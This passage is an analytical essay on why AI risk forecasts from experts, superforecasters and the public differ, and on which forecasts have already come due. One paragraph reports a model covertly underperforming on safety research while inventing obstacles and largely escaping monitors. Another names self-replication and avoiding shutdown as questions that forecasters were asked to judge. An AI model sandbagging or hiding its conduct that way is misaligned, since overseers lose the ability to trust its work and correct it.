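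Another question at the event was whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Other surveys had used the same wording, so the answers give a cleaner measure of the sample's effect. Before the talk, 93 percent of the audience agreed, compared with 70 percent of US voters in 2023 and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. AI advanced between the surveys, but that is unlikely to explain the 53-point difference between the undergraduates and the audience. Most of it probably comes from who chooses to attend a talk with that title.

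The audience's estimates also help check Field's finding that people who know more about AI safety worry more. Before the talk, attendees who had heard a lot about AI risk gave estimates similar to newcomers'. We might see this if worry leads people to the subject, since everyone in the room had already chosen to come. After the talk, people with little prior exposure raised their estimates by 12 points on average, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered them. Newcomers may have learned something or felt some pressure to agree with the speaker.

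### Whether a median stands for a shared view

Comparing medians makes each group look more united than it is. In the XPT, the superforecasters' and AI experts' median probabilities of extinction from AI by 2100 differ eightfold, but estimates within each group differ far more. Among the 88 superforecasters who answered, the highest estimate is about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one, and at least one in ten gave a probability below 1 in 5 million. Most of the 29 AI experts who answered gave probabilities between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, with two people far below the rest.

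The medians are still fairly stable. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that, for extinction from any cause, the upper end of the superforecasters' 95 percent confidence interval was only about twice the lower end. That interval shows how precisely the tournament estimated the group's median, not how closely the superforecasters agreed. Forecasts of 0.3 percent and one in a billion both help to make the median low, but they differ by a factor of three million. A shared premise could explain why both forecasters think extinction is unlikely, but it can't explain why their estimates are so far apart.

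A narrow range of answers may be a better sign of shared premises than an unusual median. Of the groups in the XPT, the 15 specialists in long-run risk agreed most closely about human extinction from AI by 2100. Their estimates varied by only a factor of 10 to 100, perhaps because they had read the same books. But they disagreed widely about extinction by 2030, and 15 people are too few to show much.

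Samotsvety's members also disagree with one another. Their estimates of the chance of a takeover by 2100 ranged from 3 to 91.5 percent. In 2024, six of them estimated the chance that AI would directly kill more than a million people in any one of the next ten years. The individual answers Samotsvety published ranged from 1 to 40 percent. For natural pandemics, where forecasters could count past cases, the range was only 10 to 30 percent. The forecaster who answered 40 percent gave a 0.4 chance of superintelligent AI within ten years, a 0.7 chance of a million deaths if it came, and a 0.2 chance if it didn't (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4). This forecaster counted wars fought with AI but was unsure whether the others did.

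Another member wrote, "I oscillate a bunch between 0.2% and 20%", a hundredfold range that is much larger than the gap between the XPT's experts and superforecasters.

### Tasks, occupations and catastrophes

AI Impacts randomly assigned conference authors different questions about when human-level AI would arrive. Some estimated when machines would outperform humans at every task, and others estimated when every occupation could be fully automated. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. An occupation seems to be a collection of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. A member of the LEAP team has said that people can reasonably dispute whether the two are equivalent, but few would expect them to differ by 69 years.

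The gap between the dates forecast for tasks and for jobs is about five times the 14-year gap between the dates that the XPT's AI experts and superforecasters gave for advanced AI. So if one survey asks safety researchers about tasks and another asks machine learning researchers about jobs, we can learn almost nothing about the two groups by comparing their dates. The wording of the extinction question made less difference, with its variants giving medians of 5 and 10 percent.

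The definition of a catastrophe can matter even more. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. Assuming that organisations and governments take no new measures, the panel put the probability of a catastrophe within five years from AI with dangerous capabilities at 21.5 percent on average. The average was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks.

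The XPT's superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01 percent. The Delphi panel's estimate was more than 2,000 times as high, but the two studies defined catastrophe differently. In the XPT, a catastrophe had to kill a tenth of humanity, roughly 800 million people. In the Delphi study, a million deaths were enough, and so was a loss of $100 billion or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". The Delphi figure is also a mean, so a few high estimates could raise it. And the panel gave more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe from environmental harm and from inequality and unemployment, even with practical safeguards. An expert could reach those numbers without considering an AI that pursues its own goals.

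Even within the XPT, a careless summary can hide a disagreement between groups. Saeri and colleagues write that the tournament's forecasters saw roughly a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI this century, but that figure was the AI experts' median. The superforecasters' median was one eighth as high.

### Percentages or "1 in X"

The XPT's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median of 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI. Their AI estimate is close to the AI experts' 3 percent, so people can give a number similar to the experts' without knowing any of their arguments.

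In a follow-up, the organisers showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a coin toss (1 in 2) and the lifetime risk of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000), and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction from AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

Neither answer looks like a considered belief. One of the examples was the 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn will become US president, so the median respondent in effect rated extinction less likely than that. The superforecasters put extinction from natural causes alone at about 1 in 23,000. The follow-up also changed both the answer format and the examples, so we can't tell which caused the fall. A reader suggested separating their effects by giving the same rare examples as percentages (0.0003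 percent for lightning) or only common examples as odds.

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the format effect had surprised the team. The employee thought the format had probably influenced tournament participants less, because most experts already had views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If the new format cut superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 and experts' by a factor of 10,000, the medians would be 0.00038 and 0.0003 percent, and the gap would almost disappear.

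That example is invented, and one result from the tournament counts against it. Specialists and superforecasters both put extinction from natural causes at around 0.004 percent, so both groups were willing to give very small percentages. Still, they had a record of past asteroid impacts to start from, and people may rely more on the format when they have nothing else. Asking a random half of each group for odds would be an easy way to test this.

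### Predicting what a panel will say

LEAP asked experts what percentage of its panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios (slow, moderate or rapid AI progress) as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23 percent, which the Forecasting Research Institute described in its first report on LEAP as the chance the average expert gave to rapid progress by 2030. Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55 percent of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55 percent chance of winning.

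The blogger titotal illustrated the consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23 percent chance, and expects 90 percent of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 percent to choose it otherwise. The institute scores the question by squared error, so the expert should answer with the average share, 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36 percent. Under the same assumptions, an expert who answered 23 percent would think the chance of rapid progress was only about 4 percent.

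This makes the question poorly suited to comparing groups. Another expert might also see a 23 percent chance of rapid progress but trust the panel more, expecting 95 percent of its members to choose "rapid" if it happened and 5 percent otherwise. That expert should answer 26 percent. The two experts' answers would differ by ten points only because they trust the panel to different degrees.

Probably few respondents did this arithmetic. The scenarios and instructions filled three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster later admitted misreading the question. So we don't know which question the 23 percent figure is an answer to.

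The LEAP team defended the design to titotal by saying that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, whereas the institute can count votes and reward accuracy. That is a good reason to ask experts to predict the panel's votes, but not to leave out the simpler question of each expert's own probability. titotal suggested asking both, then scoring the predictions about the panel. The institute corrected its wording, and Karger pointed out that none of the report's five main findings depended on this result. titotal agreed that the error didn't invalidate the rest of the report.

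Bouchard also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even the slow one included household robots that could unload a dishwasher and AI that could do about half of day-long freelance software jobs, and respondents could not choose "less than this". Offering it as the minimum might lead people to expect more progress. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covered slower outcomes too, and that some people had complained that the slow scenario had already happened. Respondents who disagree about what AI can already do may choose different scenarios even if they expect the same progress from now on.

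### Whether the questions take a side

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer the 2023 AI Impacts questionnaire after reading it. He told Scientific American that many of its questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some asked researchers to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at everything, which not all researchers accept. Dietterich thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher, took part but regretted it because the survey never specified how AI would cause extinction.

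If Dietterich is right, readers of the surveys would attribute one community's assumption to another. A researcher who never thinks about extinction might write 5 percent only because they were asked, and a reader might then conclude that the field is worried. The London survey of AI researchers gives this some support, since only 3.4 percent of answers mentioned existential risk when the question didn't mention it.

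The complaint about assuming human-level machines is less convincing, because AI Impacts asked about bad outcomes both with and without that assumption, and the estimates were no higher with it. The medians were the same, and the mean was 9 percent with the assumption (for an "extremely bad" outcome) and 16.2 percent without it (for extinction or disempowerment). The comparison is rough, because only the question with the assumption made people divide 100 points among several outcomes.

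Katja Grace replied to the critics that it matters whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, so at least one survey should ask. In response to the charge of bias from effective altruism, she said she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction, and that her colleagues' views varied more than people assume. Her response is a better defense of the survey writers' motives than of their wording, since someone who treats both sides fairly can still write a leading question.

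AI Impacts has better evidence about who responded. Grace (2017) explains in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* that invitations to the 2016 survey mentioned only "progress in the field" and a payment, so people couldn't decide whether to take part based on their views about extinction. Three-quarters of those who agreed to start reached the question about good and bad outcomes. Even if everyone who dropped out had thought the risk was zero, the median for everyone who started would be the 33rd-percentile answer among those who reached the question.

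But that doesn't cover people who never started the survey. For each researcher who answered, nearly four did not, and Grace writes that nobody knows what they think. A neutral invitation also protects less once a survey is well known. The 2023 survey was AI Impacts' third, and Dietterich was already comparing it with previous years. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who ignored her invitation, suspected that junior people with less email were more likely to reply. She also noted that AI Impacts had added conferences in 2023 but still left out the main AI ethics conferences, whose authors might have objected to the same questions as Dietterich.

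### How much each factor could explain

The table gives the main differences as odds ratios. Two rows, which compare Samotsvety with the XPT's superforecasters and the Harvard audience with conference authors, differ in both the group and the question, so their ratios reflect several causes. Every other row keeps either the group or the question roughly the same.

| What differed | Estimates | Ratio of odds |
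|---|---|---|
| XPT AI experts and superforecasters, on extinction from AI | 3% and 0.38% | 8 |
| All of Samotsvety, and the five not highly engaged in effective altruism before joining | 25% and 14% | 2 |
| Those five on AI takeover, and XPT superforecasters on AI catastrophe | 14% and 2.13% | 7 |
| Two AI Impacts wordings on extinction or disempowerment | 10% and 5% | 2 |
| Harvard audience and conference authors | About 50% and 5% | 19 |
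| The public, using percentages and using "1 in X" | 2% and 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

In the surveys with the most similar questions, the median was 10 percent for safety researchers and 5 percent for conference authors. AI Impacts produced the same difference among conference authors by rewording a question, so the gap isn't evidence that the two groups hold different premises. They may well disagree more than that about particular premises, as Field's ratings suggest, but their overall estimates don't show it. Comparisons of predicted dates between surveys are even less reliable, unless both surveys used the same definition.

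Conference authors' estimates of the probability of extinction were about 13 times as high as superforecasters'. That gap is larger than AI Impacts' rewording could explain, but nobody has tested whether the conference authors' 5 percent would change if they were asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". Many of them had thought little about the subject, so they might respond to that change more like the public than like forecasters.

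The gap between experts and superforecasters in the XPT is harder to attribute to wording, because everyone saw the same question and the wording could have produced the gap only by affecting the two groups differently. Sample composition remains a serious rival explanation, since the experts' ties to effective altruism could account for much of the gap. Sample composition could also explain the disagreement about whether world output will grow by more than 15 percent in a single year. But that disagreement is less affected by the problems with tiny probabilities, because Karger and colleagues got median answers of at least 2 percent from both groups.

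The 2023 debate had the least representative sample, but the two sides' agreement that powerful AI will probably arrive by 2100 is still informative. It shows that these 22 people disagreed about something else. Recruiting different people would change how common each side's view appears, but not that finding.

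## Forecasts that have come due and the panels of 2025 and 2026

These groups disagree mostly about the distant future, but some of their shorter-term forecasts can already be checked against what happened. Since 2025, experts and superforecasters have also been answering a new series of shared questions, and their answers can show how each group's views change as AI changes.

### The first answers from the XPT

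By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's questions had known answers. They covered biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress and that superforecasters underestimated it more.

The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions from dozens of subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages.

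| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

By Bayes' rule, each result favours the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by the ratio in the last column. Advances in language models lay behind all four results, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Multiplying the ratios, which gives about 65, would therefore make the evidence look much stronger than it is. One surprise favours the experts' view by a factor of between two and four, which is enough to take that view seriously but not enough to decide between the two views.

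The Olympiad result also shows an error that both groups shared. In 2022 the experts' median date for a gold medal was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035. Anyone comparing the groups to find a doubtful premise would have asked which date was right, but both were too late. The experts gave an 8.6 percent chance of a gold medal by 2025 and the superforecasters gave 2.3 percent, so their forecasts were much closer to each other than to the outcome. Their Brier scores were 0.84 and 0.95, while an uninformed forecast of 50 percent would have earned a better score of 0.25.

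The climate questions support the superforecasters' assumption that the world changes slowly. In 2024, machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, against forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. The climate experts and the AI experts were different people. Both groups expected faster change than the superforecasters did, but only the AI experts were closer to the truth.

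Individual forecasters of both kinds also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. Assuming slow change therefore worked well across the 38 questions, and a superforecaster could reasonably keep that assumption and make an exception for AI. But "slow change" could mean either no change or a continuation of the current trend, and where the trend is already steep, continuing it means rapid change.

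Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By comparison, educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, far more than choosing one group over the other would have.

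Neither side can use this record to support its view of the long run. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of risks by 2100 were all close to zero and not statistically significant. This is weaker evidence than it may seem that the two are unrelated, because a few dozen questions measure skill imprecisely, which makes any real correlation look smaller, and most of these questions had nothing to do with AI. A score based only on AI questions would be more relevant, but four surprises with a common cause are too few to rank people by.

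The results also don't resolve most of the disagreement, because the benchmarks measure what AI can do on a test. In the 2023 debate, the skeptics' argument that change is slow was largely about how people adopt technology, how fast economies grow and how long people stay in charge. A forecaster could be wrong by ten years about the Olympiad and still be right about these questions.

More of the XPT's questions come due in 2030. Several concern effects on the economy, such as the share of US output that comes from software and information services, and the share of people in rich countries who are in the labour force. Another question is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts gave it 9 percent.

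### Which of the debate's events have happened

Nearly all of the 2023 debate's questions have deadlines in 2030, but at least one of the events they asked about has already happened. Rosenberg and colleagues had asked whether an AI system would be responsible for solving one of the open Millennium Prize problems, an open problem from David Hilbert's list, or the Collatz conjecture. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium problems in 2000 as the most important in mathematics. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Live Science, in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is both a Millennium problem and on Hilbert's list, followed in November.

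The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and a colleague at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The answer to the debate's question depends only on whether an expert panel judges that someone found the key pieces of a solution by prompting an AI system, so the dispute over credit is unlikely to change it.

The skeptics' forecast of 20 percent was closer on this question than the concerned participants' 10 percent. But the median skeptic had said in effect that the answer wouldn't change the risk of catastrophe. The median concerned participant put that risk at 20 percent if AI solved such a problem and 23.75 percent if it didn't, so the event should, if anything, have made that side slightly less worried. Even this major achievement therefore had little bearing on their dispute, at least according to what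 both sides said in advance.

They might not say the same now. Participants had only about ten minutes for the question, and a yes-or-no answer leaves out how the event came about. A skeptic who had imagined a specialised program succeeding in 2029 might react differently to thousands of cooperating agents succeeding in 2026. Asking the same 22 people for new estimates would show how well their earlier conditional forecasts predicted their responses to events.

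There is already some reason to doubt conditional forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that concerned participants mostly didn't expect new policies to change their estimates much, although three of them lowered their estimates during the project because governments were paying more attention. Conditional forecasts can also change with more thought. One question asked about two AI disasters by 2030, the second deadlier or costlier than the first. With ten minutes to answer, the median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37 percent if this happened. When concerned participants had an hour for a version with clearer rules, their median was 17 percent.

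The question that seemed most likely to narrow the gap between the two sides is harder to assess. That question is whether METR or a similar evaluator will conclude that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. METR regularly measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete, but these measurements don't settle the question, because a model could finish a week's programming without being able to do any of these three things.

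Another question was whether there would be a significant example of power-seeking in a leading model, demonstrated by a capability for "sustained deception of human experts". In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. It completed about 10 percent of the graded items on coding tasks presented as safety research and about 16 percent on matched tasks presented as capabilities research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this, but its staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. Forecasters who accept all these facts could still answer the question differently. A worried forecaster might count this as deception of experts, while a skeptic might reply that the experts noticed and that doing bad work isn't the same as seeking power.

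The concerned side thought that by 2030 the US government would probably require developers to test AI systems before release, while the skeptics thought this unlikely. The government has not yet required it. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors, but under voluntary commitments. Four years remain, so it is too early to say the skeptics were right.

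### What experts and superforecasters told LEAP in 2025

LEAP's groups are larger and more varied than the XPT's were. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), which reports the survey's second round, covers answers from 63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks, along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

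Murphy and colleagues found that experts and superforecasters mostly agreed in the first three waves, but that experts tended to expect more progress where the two groups differed. They also found no systematic differences between the four kinds of expert, so by this measure working on AI directly doesn't give people an unusual view of how fast it will spread. The public differed more from the experts. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18 percent of US working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10 percent.

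Members of each group disagreed a lot with one another, even though the groups agreed overall. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from the uncertainty each expert expressed, and about half from differences between experts. The median forecast that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040 was 60 percent, but a quarter of experts gave more than 81 percent and another quarter gave less than 30 percent.

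That forecast put the chance of a solution above 50 percent, but it implied that one was unlikely to come so soon. Experts answered in August and September 2025, and OpenAI published its solution about a year later. If the chance were the same every year, 60 percent by 2040 would mean about 6 percent in the first year. Most experts probably thought a solution was more likely in later years than in earlier ones, which would make the first-year chance even lower.

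The experts also underestimated progress in programming. In Wave 4, which ran in November and December 2025, they forecast the best score AI would achieve on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a difficult programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives median forecasts of 14 percent for 2026 and 33 percent for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, about five years earlier than the median forecast.

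A reader of the institute's post argued that the jump was smaller than it looks. The test had only 15 hard problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, but not all the same one, so together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, which added only two to the total. This is a fair point about how much AI improved, but the experts were forecasting the best single model's score, and they were still wrong about that.

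### How superforecasters' views changed in 2026

In Wave 8, which ran in April and May 2026, the institute repeated a question from the first wave, nine months earlier, about how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. Participants divided 100 percent among the ten levels of a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 ("of the century"), agriculture at 9 ("of the millennium") and the rise of humans at 10.

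The Forecasting Research Institute compared answers from the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times:

| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |

The gap between the groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level. In 2025 superforecasters most often picked "technology of the decade" as the most likely outcome, and in 2026 they most often picked "technology of the century". The institute followed the same people, so the change can't come from recruiting different ones. But about 74 percent of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15 percent rose by more than a level and 11 percent fell by more than one.

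On some questions the superforecasters had come to expect faster progress than the experts did. One concerned METR's time horizon, the longest software task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. The median superforecaster expected AI to succeed at eight-hour tasks 80 percent of the time by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. For the end of 2026, superforecasters expected a horizon of 3.5 hours and experts 3.4. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and before the survey closed METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. By December 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so even the superforecasters may have been too cautious.

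Both groups gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most LEAP panelists would agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. This question, like the scenario question whose wording the institute had to correct, is about the panel's opinion. It is easier to interpret because forecasters estimated the probability of a majority, not a share of votes.

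In the XPT, the superforecasters' date for advanced AI had been 14 years later than the AI experts'. The two surveys define the technology differently, which may partly explain the reversal. Still, a group committed to the view that AI progress would be slow would have been unlikely to move as these superforecasters did. They may have noticed that their earlier forecasts were too low. They could also have read the first wave's results, which the institute published in November 2025, and moved towards the experts.

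The groups agreed about the size of AI's effects but less about whether those effects would be good. Among superforecasters, 69.8 percent expected AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 57.5 percent of experts. Experts were also more likely to think AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships (68.4 percent, compared with 50.9 percent of superforecasters). As the groups' estimates of what AI can do have converged, more of their remaining disagreement seems to be about what happens when people use it.

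### Harm and catastrophe

In Wave 9, in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about harm more directly. It reports that superforecasters gave a 70 percent chance, and experts 62 percent, that by the end of 2050 AI would drive an event that killed at least 50 people or did at least $100 billion of damage. The public's median was 35 percent. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

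These answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that superforecasters simply find it difficult to imagine AI doing harm. But the threshold is very low, since a global catastrophe would need at least 16 million times as many deaths. Someone can be nearly certain that a faulty system will one day cause a deadly accident and still think a global catastrophe very unlikely. The superforecasters' higher figure is therefore weak evidence about whether they have changed their minds on the risk of a global catastrophe.

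The same wave asked about global catastrophe directly, on the supposition that AI progress by 2030 turns out slow or rapid. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. The experts' median estimates of the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI were:

| If progress by 2030 is | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
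|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute's post gives only the experts' medians for this question, so it doesn't show whether superforecasters still give much lower ones.

The 10 percent estimate applies only if progress is rapid, so it can't be compared directly with the 12 percent that the XPT's AI experts gave for a catastrophe by 2100. Suppose an expert gives slow progress a 40 percent chance, moderate progress 45 percent and rapid progress 15 percent, and thinks moderate progress would mean a 5 percent risk. With a 2 percent risk under slow progress and 10 percent under rapid progress, that expert's overall estimate is 0.40 × 2 + 0.45 × 5 + 0.15 × 10, or about 4.6 percent. Compared with 12 percent, this would suggest a large fall in concern, whereas the 10 percent would suggest that experts had hardly changed their minds.

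That conclusion wouldn't be safe either, because the XPT and LEAP had different participants. Unlike the XPT's AI experts, LEAP's experts include economists and think-tank researchers who may never have worked on catastrophic risk. A panel with more economists could give a lower median even if no one had become less worried. To measure whether people changed their minds, the institute would have to ask the XPT's participants again, or follow the same LEAP panelists over time as it did in Wave 8.

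LEAP's forecasters also gave reasons similar to those in the 2023 debate. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe could grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws first.

Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50 percent chance that by 2030 the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order didn't count toward the forecast because the models were already public. The two groups don't seem to disagree about whether governments will act at all. If they disagree about whether society will respond in time, they may disagree about whether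 government action will be enough.

### Separating AI progress from its effects

A forecast of AI's impact combines a view of how capable AI will become with a view of what capable AI will do. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much each contributes to disagreement. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants spent an average of about eight hours on the survey. They forecast economic growth and other outcomes, then did so again assuming slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and said how likely each scenario was.

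Four invented forecasters show why the extra questions matter:

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise | Expected growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 4% | 2% | 2.2% |
| Ben | 50% | 4% | 2% | 3.0% |
| Cleo | 20% | 3% | 2% | 2.2% |
| Dan | 20% | 7% | 2% | 3.0% |

Ana and Ben are 0.8 points apart on expected growth, and so are Cleo and Dan. Ana and Ben disagree only about AI progress, while Cleo and Dan disagree only about its effects. News of a breakthrough could bring Ana and Ben's forecasts closer together, but it would move Cleo and Dan's further apart because both would give more weight to the scenario they disagree about.

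To do this for a whole group, Karger and colleagues combined the forecasts into one large distribution. In effect, they picked a scenario according to the group's average probabilities, then picked a forecaster, and then drew a growth figure from that person's forecast for that scenario. The variance of the resulting figures measures how widely they are spread. A standard result in statistics, the law of total variance, splits it into two parts:

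Total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between the scenarios' averages

They then divided each part into the uncertainty that individual forecasters express and the disagreement between forecasters. For economists' forecasts of US growth in the five years to 2030, the shares were:

| | Uncertainty within each forecaster | Disagreement between forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Within scenarios | 78.7% | 16.1% |
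| Between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance in the growth forecasts comes from individual economists' uncertainty. Of the part that comes from disagreement between them, about 98 percent (16.1 of 16.4 percentage points) is about what growth would be in a given scenario, and almost none is about which scenario will happen. For the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, disagreement about the outcome in a given scenario accounted for 39.7 percent of the variance, and disagreement about which scenario will happen accounted for 0.2 percent. Karger and colleagues present this as evidence against the economist Tom Cunningham's argument that the dispute over AI's economic effects is about the AI and not the economics.

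A quarter of the economists gave rapid AI progress a chance of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. This disagreement barely affected their growth forecasts because they didn't expect rapid progress to change growth very much. Their median forecast was 3.3 percent a year with rapid progress, 2.6 percent with moderate progress and 2.0 percent with slow progress. If rapid progress adds about one point to growth, raising its probability from 6.7 to 20 percent adds only 0.13 points. The same change in probability would have a much larger effect on the forecast of someone who expected rapid progress to bring 30 percent growth. The tiny share for AI progress is therefore partly a result of the economists expecting it to have small effects, and the share might be much larger among people who expect explosive growth.

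The method also does not fully separate the two kinds of disagreement. Karger and colleagues had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios for the calculation, so disagreement about which of those will happen counts as disagreement about effects. Judging by the median forecasts, an economist who leans strongly towards slow progress would expect growth of about 2.2 percent in the merged scenario, and one who leans towards moderate progress would expect about 2.5 percent. The disagreement within scenarios has a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points, so merging probably explains only a modest part of that disagreement.

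Participants may also have interpreted the same scenario differently. Each scenario combined research, programming, creative work and robotics, and two people who assumed rapid progress could have had very different robots in mind. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think it had a limited effect, because people who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same direction, expecting faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics.

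Other evidence supports their conclusion. Economists who gave rapid progress a higher probability than average predicted only slightly higher growth. When LEAP asked similar questions in February 2026, its respondents gave rapid progress a higher probability than people in this study had, but their economic forecasts were nearly the same. People seem able to raise their expectations of AI a lot without changing their economic forecasts.

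Forecasts in the study varied more within each group than between groups. Every group's median forecast for growth in the years to 2030 was 2.4 or 2.5 percent. The groups differed more on the long-run effects of rapid progress. Assuming it happens, the median forecast of annual growth in the late 2040s was 3.5 percent among economists, 4 percent among superforecasters and 5.3 percent among AI experts. Because all the groups assumed the same scenario, different expectations about whether rapid progress will happen can't explain that gap.

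None of these groups expected growth anything like what the concerned side of the 2023 debate did. That side thought it almost as likely as not that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year by 2070. Even assuming rapid progress, the median AI expert in the new study gave only a 10 percent chance that US growth would average more than 9.3 percent in the late 2040s. That forecast is for a five-year average in one country rather than a single year for the world, and the sample was only 52 people. The study's interface also displayed historical data prominently, which may have kept forecasts close to past growth. But if the difference is real, the people who expect explosive growth are a narrower group than the people who work on AI.

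The same separation could be applied to catastrophe, and LEAP's figures already limit how much of the disagreement about risk could come from different forecasts of AI progress before 2030. The median expert's estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. If everyone accepted those two conditional estimates, a person certain of rapid progress and a person certain of slow progress would differ only by a factor of five. More realistic disagreements about progress would produce smaller gaps. With just these two scenarios, raising the chance of rapid progress from 10 to 50 percent would raise the overall risk from 2.8 to 6 percent. In the XPT, the AI experts' estimate was nearly six times the superforecasters'. Disagreement about progress before 2030 would be unlikely to produce a gap that large unless the groups also disagreed about what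 happens afterwards or about how dangerous a given level of AI would be.
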